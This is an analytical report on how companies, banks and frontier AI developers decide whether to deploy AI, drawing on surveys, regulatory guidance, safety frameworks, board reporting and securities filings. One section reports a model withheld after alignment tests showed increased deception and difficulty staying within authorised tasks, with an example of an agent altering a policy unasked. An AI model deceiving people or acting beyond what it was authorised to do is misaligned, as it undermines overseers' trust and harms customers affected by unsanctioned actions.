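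The *New Risk Intelligence Report* (2025) from AuditBoard, which sells risk software, draws on a survey of more than 400 risk leaders and data from the company's platform. It describes AI deployment as stalling in "pilot mode" and reports that acceptance of AI fell by roughly 30% in July 2025 after a strong May and June, while decisions took longer. AuditBoard attributes the slowdown to unclear governance rather than refusals. But Help Net Security's *Everyone's adopting AI, few are managing the risk* describes the same data as being about AI inside risk functions. The data may therefore show auditors losing interest in their own new tools, and reveal little about whether a committee would approve an AI claims agent.

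EY's *C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed* (2026), a release dated 8 December on its US AI Pulse Survey, reports that senior leaders willingly accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect proprietary data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. This is a stated preference, and EY sells advice on all three goals.

EY's earlier *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) gives a different impression. It reports a February poll of 500 leaders at large US technology companies, in which 85% said their organisation put speed to market and iterative innovation first, while 15% said it prioritised exhaustive vetting before launch. Leaders may have become more cautious during the year, or technology companies may be keener on speed than other companies.

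### AI that never reaches the gate

A claims handler who pastes a medical report into a public chatbot has deployed AI on a small scale without going through an approval process. Corporate Compliance Insights' *67% of EMEA InfoSec Leaders Say Employees Are Using Shadow Agentic* (2026) reports that 67% of security leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa say employees use unapproved agents. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents believe employees use AI, but that figure includes use their employers have approved.

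An unapproved tool is more dangerous if it can get into company systems. Dataconomy reports that three quarters of 235 senior security leaders surveyed had discovered unauthorised AI tools with credentials or elevated access that nobody was monitoring. Saviynt, which helped produce the survey, sells software for controlling such access. The figure also doesn't distinguish companies that found one such tool from those that found hundreds.

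AI can also enter a company without review when suppliers add it to software already in use. The insurer may have approved its claims software three years ago, and an update may now add an agent that sorts claims and suggests refusals. Because the insurer didn't buy a new product, nobody submitted an intake form. Citrin Cooperman's *Redefining ERM in the Age of Shadow AI and Third-Party Risk*, an advisory firm's opinion piece without data, argues that companies inherit AI risks this way without choosing them. Reid and colleagues similarly observe that suppliers' agents in office software reach non-technical staff by default. The insurer could require suppliers to announce new AI features and ship them switched off, but a small customer may not have the bargaining power.

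Companies also officially launch agents before they can supervise them. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* reports that many organisations are still building guardrails after their agents are running. It adds that companies with better results expand gradually and build controls as they go, although well-run companies might do better for other reasons.

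EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. The other 94% may include companies with good controls on the few agents that matter most. Still, at least 35% of respondents must have agents with this authority but lack that coverage.

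Some systems reach an approver who lets them through reluctantly. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision makers, 67% of whom had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. Trend Micro sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the result. Respondents who felt pressure also didn't necessarily give in to it, though the overridden concerns are direct evidence that approval checks failed, at least in the respondents' view.

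### How one company can do both

Some surveys show both patterns. In EY's February poll, 70% of technology leaders said their company managed AI approvals centrally. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full authority to halt even a high-priority project that failed safety standards, and another 42% said halting one required the board or chief executive. Yet the same leaders reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), from another security vendor, found that 70% of respondents were using or piloting agents, but only 18% had a formal inventory of all of them. Respondents still blamed disappointing returns on governance bottlenecks more than on anything else.

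The most likely explanation is that approval processes catch projects that are easy to see. The insurer's claims agent needs a budget, a supplier contract and access to the payment system, so three departments hear about it before it can do anything. A claims handler can use a chatbot on their phone without any of these. The company may therefore spend a year on an agent with a payment limit and a rollback plan, while handlers use the chatbot every day to help decide which claims to refuse.

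A slow gate can also drive people round it. Trend Micro says that security teams who can only react to decisions from above often end up with workarounds and more unsanctioned tools. Let $v$ be the share of projects that reach the gate, and $s$ the share of bad projects that reviewers stop there. If bad projects are equally common inside and outside the gate, the share of bad projects the company accepts is

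$$A_B = 1 - vs$$

Suppose half of the insurer's projects go through review, and reviewers stop 80% of the bad ones they see. The company stops 40% of all its bad projects. Now suppose it doubles the paperwork. Reviewers stop 90% of the bad projects they see, but only 40% of projects reach them, because more teams avoid review by buying tools on a department credit card. The company now stops only 36% of its bad projects, and the extra paperwork has probably made it lose some good ones too.

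The numbers are invented, and a company that can block unapproved software may not face this trade-off. At other companies, deciding on low-risk tools within two days could improve safety more than adding another form for high-risk agents, because staff would have less reason to avoid asking for approval.

A company may deploy some AI systems too early and others too late. An insurer, for example, may hold back a good claims agent while tolerating a bad chatbot, and an average across its projects would hide both mistakes. The most worrying case is a high-stakes system that gets through with little review, such as a supplier's software update that starts suggesting claim refusals.

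### Banks and their missing rulebook for agents

American banks have had detailed guidance on approving models since 2011. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sets out the new guidance. It still covers testing, validation, monitoring and clear responsibility. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying.

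The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore use it for a statistical credit-scoring model, but not for an agent that answers complaints. Some of its principles would transfer well to these systems. Under the guidance, the amount of oversight depends on how much relies on a model and what the bank uses it for, and even a sound model can be risky if people misuse it. Models should also face "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis.

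*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June opinion article in American Banker, argues that the old guidance aimed to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. If so, it would be a rare official acknowledgement of inaction risk, but the OCC's summary doesn't mention such a risk. Looser guidance may make it easier for a bank to approve a model, but that is different from asking the bank to estimate what it loses without one.

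Leaving agents out could lead a cautious bank to refuse them because it has no accepted method for validating them, or a keen one to skip validation altogether. The article warns against treating the exclusion as permission to skip validation. It suggests that the agencies excluded these tools because the technology was changing too quickly for a fixed framework, not necessarily because governance doesn't apply.

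A framework from the OCC (2026) gives examiners a way to evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in work such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. Its 16 components include human control, testing, suppliers and independent challenge, and it also provides illustrative risk tiers. The OCC acknowledges that these systems can help banks serve customers faster and more consistently, but none of the components is devoted to the downsides of holding a system back.

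*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this may affect more institutions than the federal text. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. A bank that took the April guidance as permission to launch agents without checks may soon have to justify that decision to an examiner.

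### When a rival has already released

The companies that build the most capable models also have approval gates, and the stakes are higher than at an insurer. Their written frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. Unlike the general risk standards, they also address what happens if a competitor deploys first. Developers revise these frameworks often, so it matters which version is being cited.

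The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also committed to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

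Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar caveat that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger threshold without them. In the third version, of February 2026, Anthropic went further and separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind made the related argument that some safeguards do much less good unless every developer adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on what others did.

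The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A rival's release lowers $c_B$, the cost of accepting a bad proposal, because some of the harm would now happen anyway. It also raises $c_G$, the cost of rejecting a good one, because customers can go elsewhere. Both changes make a more lenient gate look sensible.

Critics object that the company decides for itself whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, and that one careless release could lead every company to weaken its safeguards. Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a first release creates a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and each of four followers adds 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each follower can say that its own contribution is small, but together they add 0.8 points, almost as much as the first release. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would address this only if its staff counted the risk added by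 the other followers as well as by OpenAI.

The clauses only permit weaker safeguards, so they give rivals no reason to hold back. A developer could create such a reason by promising to hold back as long as its rivals did. OpenAI does promise to stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far standards can fall.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

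For the insurer, a failing of that second kind might be an agent that can look up a policy and changes it without being told to. A company that rented the model would have struggled to detect this in its own pilot, so OpenAI's gate protected customers who had no gate that could catch it.

The model had a planned launch date and the reason for holding it back was public, so this refusal left a record that stalled projects inside companies usually don't. It also fits OpenAI's later statement, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Shelving a model is a much smaller sacrifice when its successor is only weeks away, so the episode is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if holding back meant falling half a year behind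 a rival.

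## What boards and investors are told

Directors decide how much risk a company will take with AI, but they learn about its AI systems mainly from papers that executives write. Investors usually see only a few sentences in an annual filing. At the insurer, the claims agent might appear in a risk report, which covers what could go wrong, or in a strategy paper, which covers savings, growth and rivals. Companies tend to put the harm from a bad deployment in the risk report and the loss from not adopting AI in the strategy paper. The board then gets the two estimates in different forms, checked by different people.

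### From the register to the board paper

Suppose the insurer's departments list 300 risks, and the board's risk report has room for ten. If staff choose by score, a serious failure of the claims agent, which scored 5 out of 25, will probably be left out. The risk of not adopting the agent scored 12, so it is more likely to be included, provided someone listed it. To keep the agent's failure in the report, staff would have to apply the committee's £50 million rule when choosing risks for the board as well.

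Staff can also merge all the AI risks into one line. Suppose the insurer runs five AI systems, each with a 2% chance a year of a failure costing £20 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%, and the loss in such a year will usually be £20 million. But if all five systems run on the same rented model and a bad update would break them together, the chance is only 2% and the loss is £100 million. The expected loss is £2 million a year in both cases. "AI and automation: amber" would describe either case, though a small insurer might survive a £20 million loss and not a £100 million one.

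Who writes a risk entry also affects what the board learns from it. "The agent may refuse valid claims for weeks before anyone notices" and "model performance risk, mitigated by daily sampling" could describe the same risk. Managers who want to show that they have the risk under control will prefer the second version, even if nobody has tested the daily sampling.

PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) advises executives to ask whether their board papers highlight risk and uncertainty, and whether they report failures as well as successes. PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026) reported that 82% of directors saw opportunities to improve board materials, though almost anyone would say that about papers they have to read. Directors who wanted to challenge management on strategy asked for alternative options, trade-offs and scenario analysis. This is more telling, because it suggests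 that strategy papers don't already compare full deployment with a pilot and a delay.

### Risk report or strategy paper

*AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarises a survey of 130 executives by the Conference Board, a business research group. Audit committees most often oversee AI, but since 2023 boards have been moving oversight towards technology committees, as companies come to see AI as a strategic issue as well as a risk.

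Directors also get conflicting advice. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Committees Need To Know About AI Governance* recommends putting AI oversight inside the company's existing ERM and internal controls. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* tells boards to govern AI as a transformation of the business. The fifth of its six actions is to oversee the "risks and controls that let AI scale", which assumes that AI should scale. But PwC also wants boards to agree on where to "lead, lag, or exit", which leaves room for holding back.

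The risk report covers data leaks, bias and lawsuits, so an audit committee that reads about AI only there has little reason to hurry. A board that reads only a strategy paper will learn about growth and competitors instead. Directors who receive both have to weigh an amber risk rating against a financial forecast in pounds.

Some indirect evidence suggests that boards read about the risk of not adopting AI mostly in the strategy paper. When researchers ask executives about AI risks, the most common answers are harms from using AI or from other people's use of it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 58% of the 130 executives named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company. Privacy followed with 33%, operational and implementation risk with 28%, and legal liability with 27%. The NC State ERM Initiative's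 survey with Protiviti found three main categories of AI risk. Adopting AI too late isn't one of them, although poor adoption comes under one.

AI ranks much higher on the board's general agenda. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of over 200 directors of US public companies, conducted in autumn 2025 with the research arm of Diligent, which sells software to boards. Diligent reports that AI topped board agendas for 2026, ahead of strategic planning and mergers, and that technology adoption was the top priority for capital spending.

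At many companies the risk team has little say in strategy. AICPA & CIMA found that most organisations struggle to integrate risk management fully into strategic decisions, a finding consistent with COSO's survey with Crowe. A strategy paper can therefore warn of lost customers even though no risk officer has scored that risk.

The finance department will usually test a business case, perhaps more harshly than the risk team would. But finance staff have more practice at checking a saving in claims handlers' wages than a forecast that 20,000 customers will leave because a rival pays claims faster. A modest error in that forecast would be enough to change the insurer's decision. It expected to lose £3 million a year from not adopting the agent and £4 million from serious agent failures. If the strategy team overstated the loss from inaction by more than a third, deployment would look like the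 better choice.

Some advisers encourage this sort of overstatement. Protiviti's *Executive Perspectives on Top Risks and Opportunities* (2026) tells readers that the "biggest risk organizations face today is doing nothing". The finding that follows is that 69% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that there were significant opportunities to increase revenue, which is not an estimate of what inaction costs. Protiviti also sells services to companies that decide to act. The leading long-term challenges it reports are customers and competition (42%), security and privacy (40%) and AI deployments (39%). Only 94 of the 1,540 respondents were board members, so these are mostly the views of the people who write board papers.

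### What directors say worries them

Two PwC surveys of US public company directors, a year apart, give very different impressions. In 2025, PwC asked 567 directors for their top concern about AI at their company. "Keeping pace" with AI developments came first with 43%, followed by managing its responsible use with 22%, and cybersecurity, privacy and similar risks with 19%. Directors seemed more worried about falling behind than about causing harm.

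PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* seems to show the reverse. In it, 561 directors chose up to three AI-related risks that most concerned them "from a board oversight perspective". The most common choice was cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, at 69%, while 44% chose significant investment without clear returns and 35% chose over-reliance on AI that weakens human judgment. Only a few per cent had chosen over-reliance in 2025.

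PwC changed the question, so the different answers may not mean that directors changed their minds. A director who can choose three answers may include a worry they would never rank first. The word "risk" also brings to mind breaches and lawsuits more readily than missed sales. The insurer could easily have the same problem, because a risk team that asks managers for "AI risks" will get a different list from a strategy team that asks what worries them about AI.

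The three answers PwC highlights for 2026 don't include slow adoption. But they add up to 148% out of a possible 300%, so directors may have chosen other risks quite often. The result shows that directors worry about harm, but they may also worry about delay.

The 43% in 2025 is no clearer a measure of inaction risk. PwC interprets it as a gap in knowledge, and notes that 38% of directors thought their boards got too little education on AI. A company can be ahead in using AI even if its directors don't understand how it works. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that keeping pace with AI and other emerging technology is the biggest challenge boards expect, which is ambiguous in the same way. A PwC survey of chief executives, described by BizTechReports (2026), comes closer to measuring inaction risk. In that survey, 42% said their biggest question was whether they were transforming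 fast enough.

Directors also worry about wasting money. Besides the 44% in PwC's survey, IESE Insight's *More than half of boards of directors have yet to see significant* reports that 55% of board members surveyed across 24 countries thought AI was not yet yielding significant business value. A director who believes that has a good reason to ask for a pilot. The figures suggest that boards care about more than falling behind, although a disappointed board might also conclude that it should deploy AI faster and more widely.

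The most direct measure of the fear of being outpaced by competitors is still the question Beasley and colleagues asked about competitors' use of generative AI. NC State ERM Initiative's *New Global Report* describes concern in financial services as elevated, but the figure was 33%, only slightly above the 30% for all respondents. Early adopters were the most afraid of being outpaced. Fear may have led them to adopt AI, or they may have learned from their own results what a rival could do with it.

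Those early adopters were also more likely to say that executives or the board paid attention to AI risks (65%, compared with 30% of all respondents). Many of the other companies may not yet have a board paper on AI risk.

### Who briefs the directors

A director who knows AI well could tell when a board paper lacks substance, but few boards have one. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, according to The Conference Board. Of the 130 executives it surveyed, only 23% rated their board's AI fluency as high, while 51% rated it moderate and 25% low or none.

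Boards mostly learn about AI on the job. Morrison reports that 67% build their knowledge through discussions at regular meetings, 49% through briefings by management or experts, and 42% through outside advisers. If the claims director briefs the board on the claims agent, the board is learning about the agent from its sponsor. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* likewise argues that a board can't judge a chief executive's plans independently if the chief executive is also its main source on AI. Outside advisers might help, but many also sell AI projects.

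Lawyers are one group with less to gain from an AI launch. *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey by Diligent's research arm and the law firm Wilson Sonsini of about 200 senior legal executives. About two thirds said their teams reviewed AI vendors and assessed privacy, confidentiality and intellectual property. But only 23% said their teams regularly briefed the board or senior leadership on AI risks. Oversight more often fell to IT, security or data departments, some of which presumably run the systems they report on.

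The same lawyers gave their boards an average of 2.9 out of 5 for readiness to oversee AI risk. Many chose the midpoint, as people often do when they aren't sure, so the score is weak evidence that boards are half ready. The governance answers are easier to interpret. Among respondents, 41% did not yet have a basic framework for governing AI (14% had no formal approach and 27% were still writing policies). Both sponsors sell services that would help with this. Because 51% of respondents worked at private companies, the results are less informative about listed ones.

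Talking about AI more often may not solve this. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports that organisations whose boards regularly discuss AI get significantly higher returns from it, but the returns may be prompting the discussion, since a board has more reason to keep a project on the agenda when it is making money. What directors are told matters too. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, reports a PwC finding that boards don't think highly of the information behind their companies' AI strategy.

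### What 30,000 filings contain

US listed companies must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One section describes the business, and another, "Risk Factors", lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities. The filings are useful here because they are public, unlike board papers.

For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched over 30,000 of these filings, from more than 7,000 companies, for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". They checked 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, and most of the rise came after 2022.

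For 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the description of their business, while 7% did the opposite. A company can have good reasons to warn about AI even if it barely uses it, since criminals and competitors may use it. The warnings were short, though, averaging 2.7 sentences per company.

To find out what companies were warning about, the researchers read the AI risk sentences in 50 filings for 2024. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI risk for the first time without describing AI as part of their business. Two of the researchers labelled each sentence as a legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk, or as more than one. These are the average numbers of sentences per filing that they report:

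| Group | Legal | Competitive | Societal | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 random companies | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 companies new to AI warnings | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The overall row matches a plain average of the three groups, which gives the ten technology giants a third of the weight although they are a fifth of the companies. Counting every company equally would give about 10, 7, 4 and 2. The numbers also can't be simple counts of sentences, because the 50 filings had 444 risk sentences in total, or about nine each, while the average for legal risk alone is 11. Perhaps a sentence counted twice if it mentioned both compliance costs and lawsuits. The categories are probably in the right order, but the exact averages may be unreliable.

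### Falling behind as a warning to investors

Competitive risk came second in every group, so companies tell investors about something like inaction risk. The randomly chosen companies warned of risks including falling behind in AI innovation, losing market share to new AI competitors and failing to adopt AI fast enough. Most of the risk standards prompt companies to record less than this.

But the competitive category also includes the large, uncertain investments needed to compete, which the biggest technology companies often mention. A company that fears spending too much on AI and one that fears spending too little would both add to the total. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the risk of adopting too slowly.

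The two readers also found competitive risk the hardest to recognise. They agreed on 82% of sentences, compared with 90% or more for each of the other categories. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60 for competitive risk and 0.82 for societal risk. The competitive-risk kappa implies that the readers would have agreed on about 55% of sentences by chance. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair of readers might have produced a rather different total for competitive risk.

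The societal risks in the filings were mostly cyberattacks, fraud, privacy breaches and technical limits such as bias. None of the 50 filings mentioned job displacement, environmental harm, dangerous AI capabilities, risks from interactions between AI agents, or the pollution of public information by AI-generated content. Yet 75% of the executives in The Conference Board's survey expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years.

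Those two results needn't conflict. If the insurer replaces 400 claims handlers with an agent, its shareholders may benefit from the savings. A risk section covers dangers to the company, so the handlers' job losses have no obvious place in it unless they lead to a strike or a new law. As for interacting agents, the filings covered 2024, when few companies had enough agents for this to be a problem, so filings for 2026 would be a better test.

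Large technology companies tended to blame third parties for societal harms, for example by pointing to faulty data or misuse of their models. Some other companies were more specific. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, said that neither its sponsor nor the businesses it invests in could fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs. Cognizant, an IT services company, warned that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. This is a fair warning to investors, but it means a safeguard can be listed as a threat alongside the failure it is supposed to prevent.

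### The same fear under different headings

Warnings are even more common among the largest companies. The Conference Board's *New Study* (2025) found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings available by 15 August 2025. In financial services, which includes insurers, the number of companies disclosing it rose from 14 to 63 over the same period. In a later Conference Board count, using data as of December 2025, the overall share was 83%. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a similar shift after 2023 among 350 large European companies.

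In the Conference Board's 2025 study, reputation was the most common worry, mentioned by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. In the 50 filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht studied, reputation came last. One reason is that they counted sentences, while the Conference Board counted companies, so a single sentence about reputation affects the Conference Board's figure much more. The two studies also sorted the warnings differently. The Conference Board's reputational risks include failed AI projects, privacy breaches and, as Fortune (2025) reports, competitive threats. Journal of Accountancy (2025), describing the same study, lists "business performance and competitive risk" among the other risks that companies cited.

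The word "adoption" can mislead too. The Conference Board lists 45 companies under "implementation and adoption" and eight under "technology adoption", but both categories cover risks of going ahead with AI, so they are not evidence for inaction risk. The 45 companies worried about damage to their reputation if AI projects failed to deliver or worked badly with existing systems. The eight worried about expensive platforms and disappointing returns.

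Companies tell investors much less about who oversees these risks. The proxy adviser ISS reviewed more than 3,000 US companies and found that only 245, about 8%, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI, according to *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026). Large companies are changing faster. The number of S&P 500 companies naming a committee to oversee AI more than tripled in 2025, according to an EY review described in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025). A board can oversee AI without disclosing it, so both figures probably understate how much boards oversee AI.

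### Why a warning is not an estimate

Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting "inherently defensive". If a company leaves out a risk that later hurts its share price, investors may sue or the SEC may take action, while adding a sentence has almost no downside. The insurer could warn on one page that it might adopt AI more slowly than its competitors and that its AI might treat customers unfairly. It would be better protected in court whichever happened, without having to decide which was more likely.

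This makes the growth in warnings hard to interpret. Some of it must reflect real concern, because AI became far more capable and more widely used between 2020 and 2024. Some may come from lawyers copying language from other companies' filings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found stock phrases in all three groups of companies but had no systematic way to measure how common they were. The SEC had also been warning companies about "AI-washing", meaning exaggerated claims about their AI, and this may have encouraged them to add cautious language.

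The researchers point out that legal caution can also stop a company from admitting a technical weakness, since someone might use the admission against it. The insurer might readily say that "AI systems may produce errors" but hesitate to add that its own agent wrongly refused 3% of test claims, even though an investor or claimant would want that figure.

As in a risk register, harm to outsiders clearly belongs in the filing only once it affects the company. The losses of claimants who never appeal may not qualify until a regulator or court makes the insurer repay them. Filings therefore don't reliably show whether a deployment was premature by the social test.

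A company's 10-K may tell investors little about how it weighs adopting AI against waiting. The filing comes out once a year, so an AI agent that an insurer approves in March might not affect the risk section until the following February. Even then, the insurer would not have to say whether it had considered a pilot, or what it expected a delay to cost. An investor who wanted to know whether the insurer was moving too fast would learn more from the number of agents it had piloted, expanded and withdrawn.

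## Who is blamed and who pays for each error

The people who score risks, approve AI systems and write board papers also want to keep their jobs. The insurer's claims director may lose hers if the agent refuses valid claims for six weeks, or if she turns down a good agent and customers leave. If she expects far more blame for one of these mistakes, she will try to avoid that one, however the risk register rates them. The company has a similar problem, because courts, insurers and lenders make it pay for some AI losses but not others.

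### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked 20 subjects to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but might itself kill some. The subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to 9 in 10,000, but the average answer was about 5.5 in 10,000.

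Missing information made the subjects more reluctant. In another version of the story, only some children were vulnerable to the vaccine and no available test could identify them. The average fell to about 4.4, although the overall risk was the same. A committee might react in the same way on hearing that the claims agent does badly on some unknown type of claim, even if it already knows the agent's overall error rate. (It would have a better excuse, since further testing might identify the type.)

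Ritov and Baron report that most of their subjects showed no omission bias, and that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias, so the finding may not apply to executives. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show omission bias at all. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* pooled 21 samples and found that people judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. The plausible range was wide (0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions, so a claims director with no bias of her own might still expect more blame for a bad launch than for a missed one.

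The effect can also reverse after a bad result. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) told 165 students about two football coaches who both lost a match 3–0. One had fielded three new players, and the other had kept his team the same. When the students were told nothing about earlier matches, about three quarters thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. When both teams had also lost their previous match 4–0, about two thirds thought the coach who changed nothing would feel more regret.

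An insurer that has lost customers two years running is like the losing team in the study. If the claims director keeps the old process and loses more customers, people will ask why she did nothing. If she tries an AI agent and it fails, she can say that she tried. Students guessing at a coach's regret is very different from a board judging an executive, but the study suggests that a struggling company may push its managers to deploy AI, while a comfortable one may hold them back.

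In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked online participants in Britain to imagine being a new consultant who used either an AI tool or a senior analyst's advice for a report that the client then criticised. Participants regretted using the AI tool more than using the analyst's advice, but they regretted it less if managers or colleagues normally used AI. They also tended to blame the technology less than they blamed a person, which increased their regret at choosing it. A claims director may therefore get little protection from saying that the AI agent made the mistake. However, the participants weren't managers, and the study measured imagined regret rather than blame from an employer.

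### Why a shared mistake costs less

Managers also have a reason to copy one another. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that a manager who cares about her reputation may imitate other managers' investments and ignore her own good information. This can be rational for her even though it is inefficient for society.

Suppose a mistake she makes alone costs the claims director's career $l$, a mistake that rivals also make costs her $s$, and she thinks the agent will fail with probability $p$. If rivals have already deployed similar agents, deploying costs her $ps$ on average and holding back costs her $(1-p)l$. She will deploy if

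$$p < \frac{l}{l+s}$$

If a director's rivals have all held back, she makes a lone mistake if she deploys the agent and it fails, and a shared one if she holds back and misses out. She will therefore deploy only if $p < s/(l+s)$, where $p$ is the chance that the agent fails, and $l$ and $s$ are the harm she suffers from a lone and a shared mistake. If a lone mistake harms her four times as much as a shared one, she will accept a chance of failure of up to 80% when her rivals have deployed, but only up to 20% when they have held back. If she thinks the agent has a 60% chance of failing, she will deploy it in the first case and refuse it in the second. Extra credit for being right alone would make her less inclined to follow her rivals.

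In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a shared mistake does less damage to a manager's reputation because capable managers tend to receive similar information. A manager who disagrees with a colleague therefore looks less capable, and two managers who make the same mistake may just look unlucky. In a published comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the model can copy each other's decisions even without this similarity.

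Herding can cause either error. Companies hold back until a few others have launched, then hurry to follow. Unlike the race for customers described earlier, herding can affect the insurer even if the rival's agent takes none of its business.

### What executives say they fear

In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* (2026), 65% of 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries feared that their business was missing opportunities because of a lack of investment. Cisco sells networking equipment and AI infrastructure, so it benefits if they act on that fear. TradeArabia's *CEOs betting big on AI, but the road ahead remains challenging* says the figure rose from 53% a year earlier, but the two surveys may have asked different questions. Capacity Media's *Cisco study warns of AI knowledge gaps among CEOs* reports that the 53% in the earlier survey believed they were losing a competitive edge by investing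 too little in technology. Two thirds in that survey worried about the opportunity costs of not investing more, so by that comparison the fear may not have grown.

The word "underinvesting" is also vague. *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI. Here's what they're missing* (Dunham, 2026) reports that 40% of the chief executives ranked modernising infrastructure as their top technology priority. Anna Tavis of New York University told Dunham that US markets reward spending on infrastructure but not on people. A chief executive who fears underinvesting can buy servers or train staff, and neither exposes claimants to an agent that isn't ready.

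In a survey by the consultancy ADAPTOVATE, 83% of 300 senior executives at large US and Canadian firms believed that their ability to scale AI already shaped their performance evaluation and job security (Tilo, 2026, *AI-driven job insecurity hits the C-suite amid scaling concerns*). Fewer (61%) worried that failing to embed AI within two years could be fatal to the business. Some executives may therefore have a personal reason to hurry even though they think the company could wait.

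Blame also depends on how companies measure success. A pilot that correctly shows the agent isn't ready counts against the insurer's claims director if she is judged on how widely she scales AI, but in her favour if she is judged on the quality of her decisions. The risk team may also come under pressure, since 82% of respondents in the same survey blamed slow progress on internal gatekeepers, such as the people who oversee models.

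Executives also fear failed launches. In *Risk Leaders, Don't Let FOMO Force a Hasty Move on AI*, Alms (2025) says that the fear of missing out, combined with the fear of a failure that damages both "your company and career", can cause indecision. Alms works for Aravo, which sells risk software.

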